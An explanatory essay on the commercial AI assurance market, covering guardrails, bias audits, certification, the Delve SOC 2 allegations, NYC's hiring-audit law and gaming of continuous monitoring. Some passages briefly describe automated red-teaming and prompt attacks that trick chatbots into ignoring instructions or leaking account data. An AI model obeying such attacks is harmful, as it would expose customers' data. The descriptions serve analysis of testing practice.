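# Commercial AI assurance: vendor incentives and checkbox compliance

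## What AI assurance vendors sell and who relies on it

AI assurance is any paid service meant to justify confidence that an AI system is safe, fair, secure or lawful. Accountancy firms, certification bodies, security testers, software start-ups and AI companies themselves sell it. The buyers are developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which put AI systems to use and often build them on another firm's model. An assessor is a seller that judges a system or a company and reports a result. Relying parties are the customers, insurers, regulators and members of the public who act on that result without paying for it.

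A bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions might buy one from a supplier, which rents the underlying language model from a developer. The bank would then add its own fee schedules and complaints rules. Before launch, its risk committee would want some evidence that the chatbot will not invent a fee waiver, reveal one customer's balance to another or serve some customers worse than others. Vendors would offer the bank and its supplier six different products.

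### The products

A guardrail is software that sits between the customer and the model. Each incoming message goes first to a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, which scores it against a list of forbidden categories. If the score passes a set threshold, the software blocks the message or substitutes a stock reply. It runs the same check on the chatbot's answer before the customer sees it. The bank can add its own rules, such as no investment advice. The bank receives a running service, a log of what the software blocked and perhaps the vendor's own accuracy figures, but no signed opinion.

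In automated red-teaming, one model writes hostile prompts, the chatbot answers, and a second model judges whether the answer broke the rules. The program then rewrites the most promising attacks and tries again, often thousands of times. The product is a report with the attacks' success rate and transcripts of those that worked. A testing firm may put its name to the report, but no outsider does if the supplier runs the software itself. In DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 50 AI security providers described their most popular services. They mentioned penetration testing (hacking a system with its owner's permission) most often, and for AI systems this commonly included red-team exercises. Many still used test methods they had devised themselves, so success rates from different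 firms may not be comparable.

A bias audit compares outcomes across groups of people. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain one every year from an independent auditor and to publish a summary. The central figure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. A chatbot doesn't select people, so the bank's auditor must first decide what counts as a good outcome. If the chatbot passes 60% of younger customers' fraud complaints to a human investigator and 45% of older customers', the ratio is 0.75. The auditor signs that number, but the calculation doesn't show whether 0.75 is acceptable. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) treats that as a separate question to be answered by separate standards.

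A model evaluation tests the language model, not the chatbot built on it. The evaluator runs a set of tasks and reports scores, for example on how accurate the model's answers are or how readily it helps with a cyberattack. Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish the results, while private evaluators and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run others. Whoever runs a test vouches for its score, but none of them has tested the model with this bank's fee schedule in it.

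The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which it governs its AI. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certification body then issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly check visits. If a bank's chatbot supplier holds a certificate, the bank knows something about how the supplier runs its affairs but much less about the chatbot itself.

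Compliance-automation software prepares a company's compliance paperwork. It connects to the company's cloud accounts and staff records, collects evidence that the required controls exist, flags gaps and fills in policy templates. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes one form of it, an AI-powered "compliance dashboard" that gathers live data from a company and writes a report on its compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act. The software vendor doesn't sign anything, but an auditor may later sign an opinion based on the paperwork. Accountants do this for SOC 2 reports, which cover a service company's security controls and have failures of their own.

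### Audit, assurance, evaluation and certification

Vendors and researchers use the terms "assurance", "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely. "Assurance" came from accountancy, and the UK government uses it for the whole activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. An evaluation is the measuring part. It produces a score, which counts as a pass or a fail only when somebody sets a pass mark. An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports where it falls short. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

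In the bank's case, running 1,000 test conversations and counting the errors is an evaluation. Comparing those errors with the bank's conduct rules and reporting the breaches is an audit. If a certification body had a standard for banking chatbots and declared that the bank's chatbot met it, that would be product certification, which is different from the supplier's management-system certificate.

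Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish audit from assurance more sharply. In their account, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after launch, to find fault. Assurance also examines the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. Their prototype includes interviews with everyone from managers to end users, and a grid for scoring an organisation's practice at each stage. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this "audit".

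The phrase "third party" causes more trouble because it implies independence. Kim and colleagues use it for anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. Groves and colleagues reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, and call an assessor with such a contract a second party. ISO treats certification as third-party by definition, although the company seeking the certificate usually hires the certifier. The chatbot supplier's certificate is therefore third-party evidence under ISO's definition but second-party evidence under the one Groves and colleagues use. When a buyer asks for "independent third-party assurance" on a procurement form, the supplier cannot tell from the phrase which definition the buyer means.

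"Without standards we have advice, not assurance," the UK government wrote in 2024. By that test, much of what vendors sell as assurance is advice. Buyers may also expect more from a proper certificate than it provides. According to the ISO vocabulary reproduced on Gaia-X's *Attestation* page, a statement of conformity does not of itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

### Who pays and who relies

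The table follows the money for the bank's chatbot. The payer can vary from deal to deal; these are typical arrangements.

| Product | Usual payer | Object of the check | Who relies on it | Who suffers if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Bank or supplier | Each message | Bank, its customers | Customers who get a harmful answer or no answer |
| Automated red-teaming | Supplier or bank | The chatbot before launch | Bank, its insurer | Customers whose data leak, then the bank |
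| Bias audit | Bank | Outcomes by group | Regulator, customers | The group that gets worse service |
| Model evaluation | Developer | The language model | Supplier, bank | Everyone who uses a product built on the model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Supplier | The supplier's management system | Bank, investors | Bank and its customers |
| Compliance software | Supplier | The supplier's records | Auditor, bank | Anyone who trusts the resulting report |

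Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the deadline for disputing a card payment has passed, and she gives up £900. She did not choose the supplier and has never heard of the certification body. The supplier paid for the certificate, and the bank relied on it when it signed the contract. The certificate may even have been accurate, since it described procedures that the supplier did have. Only the supplier and its assessor, which both had something to sell, had any say in how thorough the assessment was. This client-pays arrangement, in which the assessed company selects and pays its assessor, creates conflicts of interest.

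More outsiders now rely on such results. In *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), published by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, the consultant Tim Gordon said that companies without AI assurance could still get insurance. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an article from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, reports that by June 2026 insurers were considering assurance practices in their coverage decisions and investors were asking for assurance evidence before investing. It also notes that most organisations buy their AI rather than build it, which puts many of them in the bank's position.

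The 35 members of the public in the focus groups for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) did not always want to understand assurance in depth. They looked for shortcuts, such as a familiar brand or a kitemark, a quality symbol found on crash helmets. They also thought assurance would not be trustworthy if it came only from a profit-motivated AI developer.

### Why the quality of assurance is hard to see

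In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. Every car could then be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. But the buyer cannot see *x*. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth 0.75*p* to the buyer, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, average quality stays at 1, which is worth only 1.5 to the buyer, so no cars are sold at any price.

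Real markets seldom vanish like this, partly because institutions develop to prevent it. Akerlof's examples were guarantees, brands and licensing. AI assurance is a similar remedy. The supplier knows more about its chatbot than the bank does, and an assessor's report should narrow the gap. But the bank cannot judge the quality of the report either. An assessor who spends six weeks on the chatbot and one who spends two days can deliver reports that look equally professional. If buyers will not pay extra for the six weeks, the careful assessor has to work less thoroughly or leave the market.

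Michael Darby and Edi Karni called goods of this kind credence goods in "Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud" (1973), meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality even after using them. A patient who recovers fully from an appendix operation, for example, may never learn whether it was needed. Darby and Karni were interested in sellers who both diagnose a fault and repair it, since these sellers gain from finding more to repair. The same concern applies to AI assurance. The DRCF, a joint forum of UK regulators, interviewed assurance providers and reports in *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) that many of them also offer solutions for the weaknesses they identify.

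AI assurance is a strong example of a credence good, partly because the system changes after the test. Once the developer updates the model, the supplier rewrites the chatbot's instructions or the bank uploads a new fee schedule, the report on file describes an earlier version of the chatbot. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to similar questions, as Gordon noted in the ICAEW article.

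He also asked there, "What are we actually assuring for or against?" The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that technical standards for AI systems and their assurance were still developing, and that the quality of the services on sale was "currently unclear". Assessors' access to the system also varies widely. Some can inspect its inner workings, while others see only documents because clients fear for their trade secrets or do not want to delay a launch. When a separate company supplies the chatbot, the bank may be unable to grant access even if it wants to.

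Rare failures are the hardest to test for. If a tester samples 1,000 realistic conversations and the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^1000, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.3%. So a clean result is compatible with three serious errors in every thousand conversations, and a bank that handles two million a year could have 6,000. Many would go unseen, because customers like the one who gave up her £900 believe the chatbot and have no reason to complain.

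Buyers can check some assurance findings more easily than others. If a red-team report includes a prompt that made a bank's chatbot reveal someone's balance, the bank can confirm the problem by entering the prompt itself, perhaps after a few tries. A report that found no problems, which is mostly what buyers pay for, is much harder to check because it contains no such prompt.

### The size of the market

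The newest official count of the whole market dates from November 2024, when DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly, sales minus what the firms buy from others). *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, published in June 2026 by BCS, the professional body for IT, still gave the same value for the market. Only 84 of the 524 firms were specialists in AI assurance, up from 17 in a government study a year earlier. Another 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were companies that use AI and had built assurance in-house. The largest group, 225 firms or more than two-fifths of the total, were AI developers, which also make the kind of product that AI assurance is meant to check.

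Forecasts for the UK's AI assurance market in 2035 range from £6.53 billion, if growth continues at its recent pace, to the UK government's £18.8 billion, if barriers to AI adoption fall. The wide range suggests that the market's future size is very uncertain. Frontier Economics, the consultancy behind the 2024 estimates, thinks the market is smaller than it should be. Its report *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists information asymmetries and positive externalities, which are benefits to people other than the buyer, among the causes. For example, a bank's customers benefit from a careful audit but pay nothing towards it, so the bank has reason to buy a less careful audit than they would want.

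DSIT's newer figures cover only AI security, where it reports 111 UK providers in 2026, up from 66 a year before. Of the 236 services that providers described, 35% were free to the client and 37% cost £50,000 a year or more. A few providers said their services were still at the proof-of-concept stage, which may explain some of the free ones. A bank could not infer much about quality from these prices.

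What buyers want seems to depend on who would bear the loss. AI security providers most often said that keen clients wanted protection against data breaches, which hurt the client directly, though the sample was small and these are sellers' accounts of their customers. In the broader market, many providers told DRCF that reputation was their clients' main reason for buying, with foreign rules such as the EU AI Act and New York's bias-audit law growing in importance. Few buyers are well placed to ask hard questions. In DSIT's research, 98% of UK businesses had heard of risk assessments and 94% of compliance audits, but only 62% had heard of bias audits and 35% of red teaming.

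A client who buys assurance for its reputation or to satisfy a rule may be content with the document alone. Providers warned the DRCF that standards without enforceable regulation could reduce assurance to "checkbox exercises". Checkbox compliance means meeting the formal requirements of an assessment while revealing little about the risk the assessment was meant to address.

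## Checkbox compliance and the information a certificate carries

Suppose the bank's contract requires its chatbot supplier to review the chatbot's errors every month. The supplier could hold a ten-minute meeting each month, file the minutes and never open a transcript, and an auditor could truthfully record that it had met the requirement. A supplier that studied every error would have filed much the same minutes. In checkbox compliance, a company really does meet the formal requirement, but companies that control the risk badly meet it about as often as companies that control it well.

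If the supplier wrote up meetings that never took place, it would be committing fraud, which an auditor could catch by comparing the minutes with staff calendars. That check would not detect meetings that took place but were pointless. Addressing those calls for a better requirement, such as a list of the errors found and the fixes made.

An honest assessment can also be narrow. A tester might try 1,000 times to get a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, fail every time, and state in the report that nobody tested the chatbot's fee advice. The bank then has good evidence about one risk. A problem arises only if someone there treats the report as clearance for the whole chatbot.

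An undemanding requirement can be worth having even if it doesn't help buyers tell suppliers apart, because it can change what suppliers do. If the bank's contract required suppliers to keep their chat logs for a year, almost all of them would comply, and the bank would learn little about which were careful. But the logs would let the customer who lost £900 prove what the chatbot told her.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

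Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, can quantify this. The probability that a system is adequate, given that it passed, is the share of all systems that are adequate and pass, divided by the share that pass. Suppose 700 of 1,000 systems are adequate. A buyer who knows nothing else should be 70% confident that any one of the 1,000 is adequate. A careful assessor passes 95% of the adequate systems and 20% of the inadequate ones, while a lenient assessor passes 99% of the adequate systems and 95% of the inadequate ones.

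| | Careful assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate systems that pass (of 700) | 665 | 693 |
| Inadequate systems that pass (of 300) | 60 | 285 |
| All passes | 725 | 978 |
| Adequate share of the systems that pass | 92% | 71% |
| Adequate share of the systems that fail | 13% | 32% |

A pass from the careful assessor raises the buyer's confidence from 70% to about 92%. A pass from the lenient one raises it to about 71%, which is hardly worth paying for. The difference comes from the ratio between each assessor's two pass rates, which is 4.75 (95 to 20) for the careful assessor and 1.04 (99 to 95) for the lenient one. Checkbox compliance is assessment with a ratio close to 1. At exactly 1, a pass carries no information, however long the report is.

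Buyers rarely know either rate, because someone would have to determine independently which systems were adequate. The overall pass rate is a poor substitute. The lenient assessor passes 98% of its clients, but a strict one might too if its clients fix every fault it finds before it issues the certificate.

The best defence of light-touch certification is that companies repair their systems while preparing for it. If those repairs left 85% of systems adequate by the time of assessment, a buyer could be about 86% confident in a system that the lenient assessor had passed. Nearly all of that confidence would come from the repairs rather than the assessment. But the buyer cannot see whether companies made those repairs, and the lenient assessor barely checks.

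Relying parties seldom see the failures in the table's last row. A client that pays for an assessment can usually decide who receives the result, so it may release the report only if it is a pass.

### Why a certifier may profit from revealing little

An assessor can sell uninformative certificates without being lazy or corrupt. In "Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries" (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a certifier with a monopoly may earn the most by revealing almost nothing. In his model, sellers know the quality of their products but buyers do not. The certifier, which can discover the quality of any product, announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and each seller then decides whether to pay. Buyers see what the certifier has published, or that it has published nothing, and bid what they think the product is worth.

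In an example with invented prices, chatbots are worth between £20,000 and £100,000 to buyers, with every value equally common. The certifier publishes only a list of the sellers that paid. If every seller pays, a chatbot on the list is worth £60,000 on average, so buyers bid that much. They assume that an unlisted seller has something to hide, so they bid only the minimum of £20,000 for its chatbot. Being on the list is therefore worth £40,000 to every seller, good or bad, and the certifier can charge almost all of that. The maker of the best chatbot wants to stand out but has no way to prove its quality.

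The certifier would earn much less from full disclosure. If it published each chatbot's true value, makers of poor chatbots wouldn't pay to have theirs revealed. Its most profitable fee would be £20,000, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so it would earn an average of £10,000 per seller instead of £40,000. If some products are worth less than nothing to buyers, Lizzeri's certifier gains by screening those out and publishing only that the rest met the minimum, much like a pass-or-fail certificate with a low pass mark.

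AI assurance is not a monopoly, and in Lizzeri's model competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure, though rival certifiers may also compete by being lenient. The part of his argument that applies best to AI assurance is that sellers will pay for a certificate that carries no information as long as buyers punish sellers without one.

Business software buyers punish vendors that lack proof of compliance. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the compliance-software company Scytale advertised on billboards and a truck with an LED screen during New York Tech Week in June 2026. Its message to start-ups was that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report and they didn't have one. Christina Cacioppo, who runs the rival firm Vanta, made the same commercial case in Fortune's *55% of companies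 say security risks are at a high* (2024), arguing that compliance "should be a revenue-driver".

A start-up with a deal on hold wants the audit report quickly and cheaply. A more thorough audit would cost more, take longer and might find a problem, yet it would tick the same box on the customer's procurement form. The procurement officer may also be content, since a report on file proves that she asked for one. Certification to AI-specific standards, such as the private AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, would face the same pressure if customers made it a condition of sale.

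### The allegations against Delve

The accounting commentator Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that only a licensed accountancy firm can carry out a SOC 2 examination. A Type I report covers the design of a company's security controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. The company describes its own systems and controls, and the auditor is supposed to design and run the tests and write the conclusions.

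Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 to speed up compliance. They promised that AI agents would gather the evidence and make a company compliant in days instead of months. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*, an article for the business magazine Inc., that Delve went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. Delve told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

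On 18 March 2026 a pseudonymous author, who claimed to work for one of those customers, accused the company of faking compliance. Deepdelver's (2026) main allegations in *Delve* were that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself before any auditor had seen evidence, that audit firms then signed the reports without real checks, and that Delve's software offered clients ready-made evidence of things that had not happened, including minutes of board meetings.

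The evidence came mostly from a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' draft reports. Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same stock sentence about security software in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports in this set gave the same conclusions for four controls, with the same word missing. Each also recorded that the client had suffered no security incident, made no significant change to key staff and lost no customer during the audit period. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had filled in the description of its company.

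The stock sentence is weak evidence, because companies with similar controls may well describe them in similar words. The statement about lost customers is much harder to explain that way, because it is a factual claim about each company. If each of the 259 companies had only a 10% chance of losing a customer during the period, independently of the others, the chance that none of them lost one would be about 1 in 700 billion. But the files were drafts, and an auditor could have corrected them before signing. Deepdelver compared drafts with the final reports of a few clients and reported that only the signature had changed. This suggests that other drafts were also signed uncorrected, but hundreds of final reports remain unexamined, and nobody can tell from a draft what tests an auditor later ran.

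Delve denied the accusations two days later in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, stating that it does not issue audit reports. It said that its software collects information and supplies a draft, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also said that the templates came from the auditors, that shared standards naturally produce shared wording, and that the pre-filled minutes and policies were starting points for clients to edit. This account could explain the repeated sentence about security software, but it doesn't explain why a draft would contain findings about a client's staff and customers before anyone had checked.

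In a second, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He offered every active customer a free new audit and penetration test, said that Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, and halted any automation involved in the auditors' work. He did not admit fraud, and claimed that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen its data and used cherry-picked screenshots in a smear campaign. If true, this would cast doubt on the leaker's motives, but the stolen documents could still be genuine. Sherry reported that Kaushik had confirmed the leak to clients in December while assuring them that their reports were valid.

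Several clients reacted in public. Sherry reported that Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, had reviewed itself, found gaps "between policy and implementation", and hired one of Delve's rivals. The review concerned Wispr Flow's own controls and did not establish that Delve had committed fraud. On 4 April Kocalar announced that Delve and Y Combinator had parted ways, according to Analytics Drift's *Delve Removed from Y Combinator After Fake Compliance Scandal Rocks AI Startup*. On 12 May, Kubinec (2026) still wrote of "allegations of cutting corners" in Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million to keep compliance from slowing down business*. Neither Sherry nor Kubinec reports that any court, regulator or professional body has ruled on the allegations.

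Deepdelver's description of being a customer may be the most useful part for understanding the market. The price of a SOC 2 report fell from $15,000 to $6,000 once the client mentioned a competitor, and the lower price included an ISO 27001 security certificate and a penetration test. The client adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken a week. Quite a few of its large customers never opened the finished report. Others asked to see the penetration test and the risk assessment, and the client lost some of those deals because it had no honest answers. This account comes from one anonymous company with a grievance, but it fits a market in which a weak report satisfies buyers unless they ask for the evidence behind it.

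If Deepdelver is right, this was fraud. If Delve is right, its clients took part in something closer to checkbox compliance, with honest auditors working from heavily standardised paperwork. Either way, relying parties have a problem, because a conclusion that appears in every report, whatever the company did, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change their confidence. One client, the software company Scape, drew the right distinction within two days. Its *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) maintained that Scape's security controls existed independently of Delve and that the open question was whether Delve had properly verified them. Scape may be correct about its controls, but its customers had to take its word for that, and they could have done so without a SOC 2 report.

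Investors may also have relied on these reports. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, at least one listed company reportedly cited an audit obtained through Delve in its filings with the US securities regulator.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Delve's clients at least had reports for people to inspect. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, it was unclear what to conclude when an employer published nothing.

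New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must publish the audit results and notify candidates. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) sets out three conditions a tool must meet for the law to cover it. The tool must use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI; the employer must use it to screen people or make an employment decision; and it must "substantially assist" or replace human discretion. The city's rules define the last condition narrowly. To meet it, an employer must rely on the tool's score alone, give the score more weight than any other single factor, or let the score overrule a conclusion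 reached in another way. A firm whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight can decide for itself that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers were complying in the law's first year. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

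The 18 audits found among the 391 employers are consistent with either high or low compliance. If only 5% of the employers used a covered tool, about 20 of them had to publish an audit, and 18 audits would be close to full compliance. If half of them used one, fewer than one in ten complied. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no hiring software, uses some but considers it outside the law, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues named this condition "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation.

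Employers' discretion also makes the published audits harder to interpret. Nearly all of the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American employment lawyers traditionally start to suspect discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.6 could stop using the tool, or give the tool's scores slightly less weight and conclude that it no longer had to publish. Applicants would never see the bad result in either case, so the published results are a selected sample.

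These counts come from early in the law's life. The next detailed look came in December 2025, when the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

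Two public bodies examined the same companies under the same law and reached very different counts, which suggests that how carefully they checked mattered a great deal. But even the Comptroller's staff could call their 17 cases only potential violations. The reason may be that, according to a summary from DiNapoli's office reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants often did not know that software had screened them.

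DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. The city council has since ordered more research through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. In August 2026, a legal briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the "significant enforcement gaps" that the Comptroller had found.

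To address the employers that posted nothing, the city could require every large employer to file a short declaration stating that it uses no automated hiring tool, that it uses one but considers it exempt for a stated reason, or that it has published an audit. An employer could still lie, but an inspector could compare the declaration with the employer's software invoices, and failing to file would itself be a violation. Stricter auditors would not solve this problem, because the employers that posted nothing may never have hired one.

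### Gaming continuous monitoring

An annual audit goes out of date when the system changes, so many vendors and regulators favour continuous monitoring. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. More frequent checks should make a certificate more informative, provided the company under review cannot shape the data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated companies that can shape the data used to assess them.

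The simulation runs for 12 rounds, which for the bank's chatbot could be 12 months. The true performance figure drifts a little each month. The company reports a figure and the number of records behind it, and the auditor checks the figure only in some months. When it checks, it learns the true figure and raises an alarm if the gap between the true and reported figures is too large to be due to chance. For a reported rate *r* based on *n* records, and with no extra tolerance, it raises the alarm when the gap exceeds 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

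The company can get an exaggerated figure past the auditor by using a smaller sample, because that formula then allows a larger gap. If the supplier reports that the chatbot handled 90% of fraud complaints correctly when the true figure was 85%, the gap is 5 percentage points. With a sample of 1,000 complaints, the auditor allows a gap of 1.9 points and catches the exaggeration, but with 100 complaints the auditor allows 5.9 points and misses it. In one of the five tactics in the simulation, which Burnat and Davidson call attrition, the company cuts its sample from 1,000 records to 100 when results are poor and adds 5 points to the figure.

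The other tactics are just as ordinary. A company can report figures from two rounds earlier, so that bad news arrives late. It can consistently use a flattering definition, which adds 5 points every time. It can calculate the figure in five defensible ways and report the highest. With the spread that Burnat and Davidson assume, this adds between 4 and 5 points on average. A company that knows the audit dates can also report honestly in those months and exaggerate in the rest.

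Burnat and Davidson prove that a company can exaggerate under any auditor that follows a fixed timetable and uses only the rule above. If the auditor skips a month, the company can exaggerate in that month. If the auditor checks every month, the company can still exaggerate by reporting on small samples, as long as the exaggeration fits within the wider margin. Moving from annual to constant checks therefore closes only the first loophole.

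They also tested some countermeasures. One auditor flagged any report based on fewer than 500 records, which deals with the small samples. Another made two scheduled checks and, if it found a suspicious gap, checked every month afterward. This failed completely against a company that knew the two dates, because the company was honest on both and so never triggered the extra checks.

When the auditor chose its months at random and kept them secret, the company could no longer arrange to look perfect whenever the auditor checked. If an auditor secretly picks four months out of 12 at random, a supplier that exaggerates in two months has a 58% chance of an audit in at least one of them. A supplier that exaggerates in eight months escapes only if the auditor picks exactly the other four, a chance of one in 495.

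Constant checking also produces more false alarms. An honest company with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each month has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The auditor can raise the alarm threshold to prevent this, but Burnat and Davidson found that doing so delays the detection of companies that pick their best figure each time. An auditor whose clients can dismiss it has a reason to prefer the higher threshold.

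None of this shows how often real companies cheat. Burnat and Davidson chose their settings partly to trigger the tactics they wanted to study, did not fit them to any company's data, and gave the simulated companies no profits to pursue. The simulation makes monitoring easier in one respect, since the auditor always learns the true figure when it checks, while many AI assessors see only what the client shows them.

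That limitation matters for compliance software, which vendors often sell as continuous monitoring. Deepdelver alleged that most of Delve's connections to clients' systems were just places to upload screenshots, while Delve said it supported more than 120 automated integrations. If a client's own staff choose the screenshots, checking them every day instead of once a year adds little. The bank would learn more from a few hundred conversations an assessor pulled directly from the chatbot's logs, on dates the supplier didn't know in advance.

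## Conflicts of interest when the assessed company pays

An assessor that pulled conversations from the chatbot's logs on unannounced dates would find more errors than one that accepted the supplier's screenshots. It would also give the supplier more trouble, and the supplier could hire somebody else the following year. The usual argument against client-pays assessment generalises from this:

1. The client selects its assessor.
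2. The client prefers a favourable result.
3. The assessor wants the client's future fees.
4. Relying parties cannot see how rigorous the assessment was.
5. Therefore assessments become less rigorous.

An assessor decides how many conversations to sample, whether to accept the client's explanation for an odd result, and whether to call a fault major or minor. In each decision, the assessor can slightly favour the client without anyone thinking it dishonest.

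### How well the premises hold

Clients select the assessor for most of the assurance products that the bank and its supplier buy. This gives them influence only if they have several assessors to choose from and can guess which ones are lenient. A customer can limit that influence by restricting the choice. If the bank accepted reports from only three named firms, the supplier would still pay for the assessment, but it would have to choose a firm that needed to keep the bank's confidence.

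Whether the client prefers a favourable result depends on who will read the report. A company that fears a data breach wants to know about flaws in its security, and it can fix them privately. If a customer or regulator will see the report, the company has more reason to want a favourable result. Even then, a supplier with a good chatbot might want a strict assessor, because a pass from a strict assessor is better evidence. But the stricter pass helps the supplier more only if buyers can tell strict assessors from lenient ones. Otherwise, the supplier may as well take the easier test.

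Assessors want future fees, but the importance of a single client varies. Losing one client would barely affect a certification body with 2,000, though it would matter more to the manager who looks after that client and nine others, particularly if her bonus depended on keeping them.

The best supported of the four premises is that relying parties cannot see how rigorous an assessment was, for the same reasons that AI assurance is a credence good. There are exceptions, such as a red-team report with attacks that the buyer can repeat.

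Rigour can fall across a market even if no assessor lowers its standards, because clients that fail can move to another assessor. This is called assessor shopping, or rating shopping in credit ratings. Suppose the careful and lenient assessors from the earlier example each start with half of the 700 adequate systems and half of the 300 inadequate ones. Each year, clients that fail move to the other assessor for the next test, clients that pass stay, and no client repairs its system. The careful assessor's number of clients drops from 500 to about 374 after one year and about 343 after two. After the first year, the lenient assessor has more than 260 of the 300 inadequate systems.

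### Conflicts other than the fee

Dependence on fees is one of four conflicts of interest, and they need different remedies. An assessor may also sell the client advice or a product to fix the faults it finds. An assessor that designed the client's complaints procedure last year would now be assessing its own work.

Familiarity is harder to regulate because it also has benefits. An auditor in her sixth year with the same supplier knows where the errors usually are. But she has also accepted the same explanation for them five times, so it would be awkward to reject it now. American law deals with this in financial audits of listed companies by requiring the lead partner to step aside after five years.

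The last conflict is the supplier's control over access, scope and publication. The supplier can decide which logs the assessor sees, pay for a test of data leaks but not of fee advice, and keep a bad report to itself. This would remain a problem even if a government fund paid the assessor, and it also affects assessors that charge nothing.

### Selling the test and the repair

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he describes how he thinks AI security firms win customers. A company's head of security hears that attackers can trick language models into ignoring their instructions, and calls a vendor. The vendor runs its automated red-teaming software against the company's models and shows that they can produce anything from bad customer advice to hate speech. Alarmed, the head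 of security asks what to do. The vendor also sells a guardrail that it says will catch almost every attack, and the company signs a large contract.

Schulhoff's main objection is that the first step always succeeds. No current language model resists every attack, so red-teaming software will find thousands of successful prompts against any company's system. If so, a failed test is as uninformative as a pass from a lenient assessor, because every system gets the same result and the buyer cannot learn whether its own is worse than others. The test also doesn't show whether the failure matters. A chatbot that a user persuades to write something offensive may embarrass the bank, but one that can read account records and send emails could cause a serious data leak. A vendor selling a guardrail has little incentive to explain this difference.

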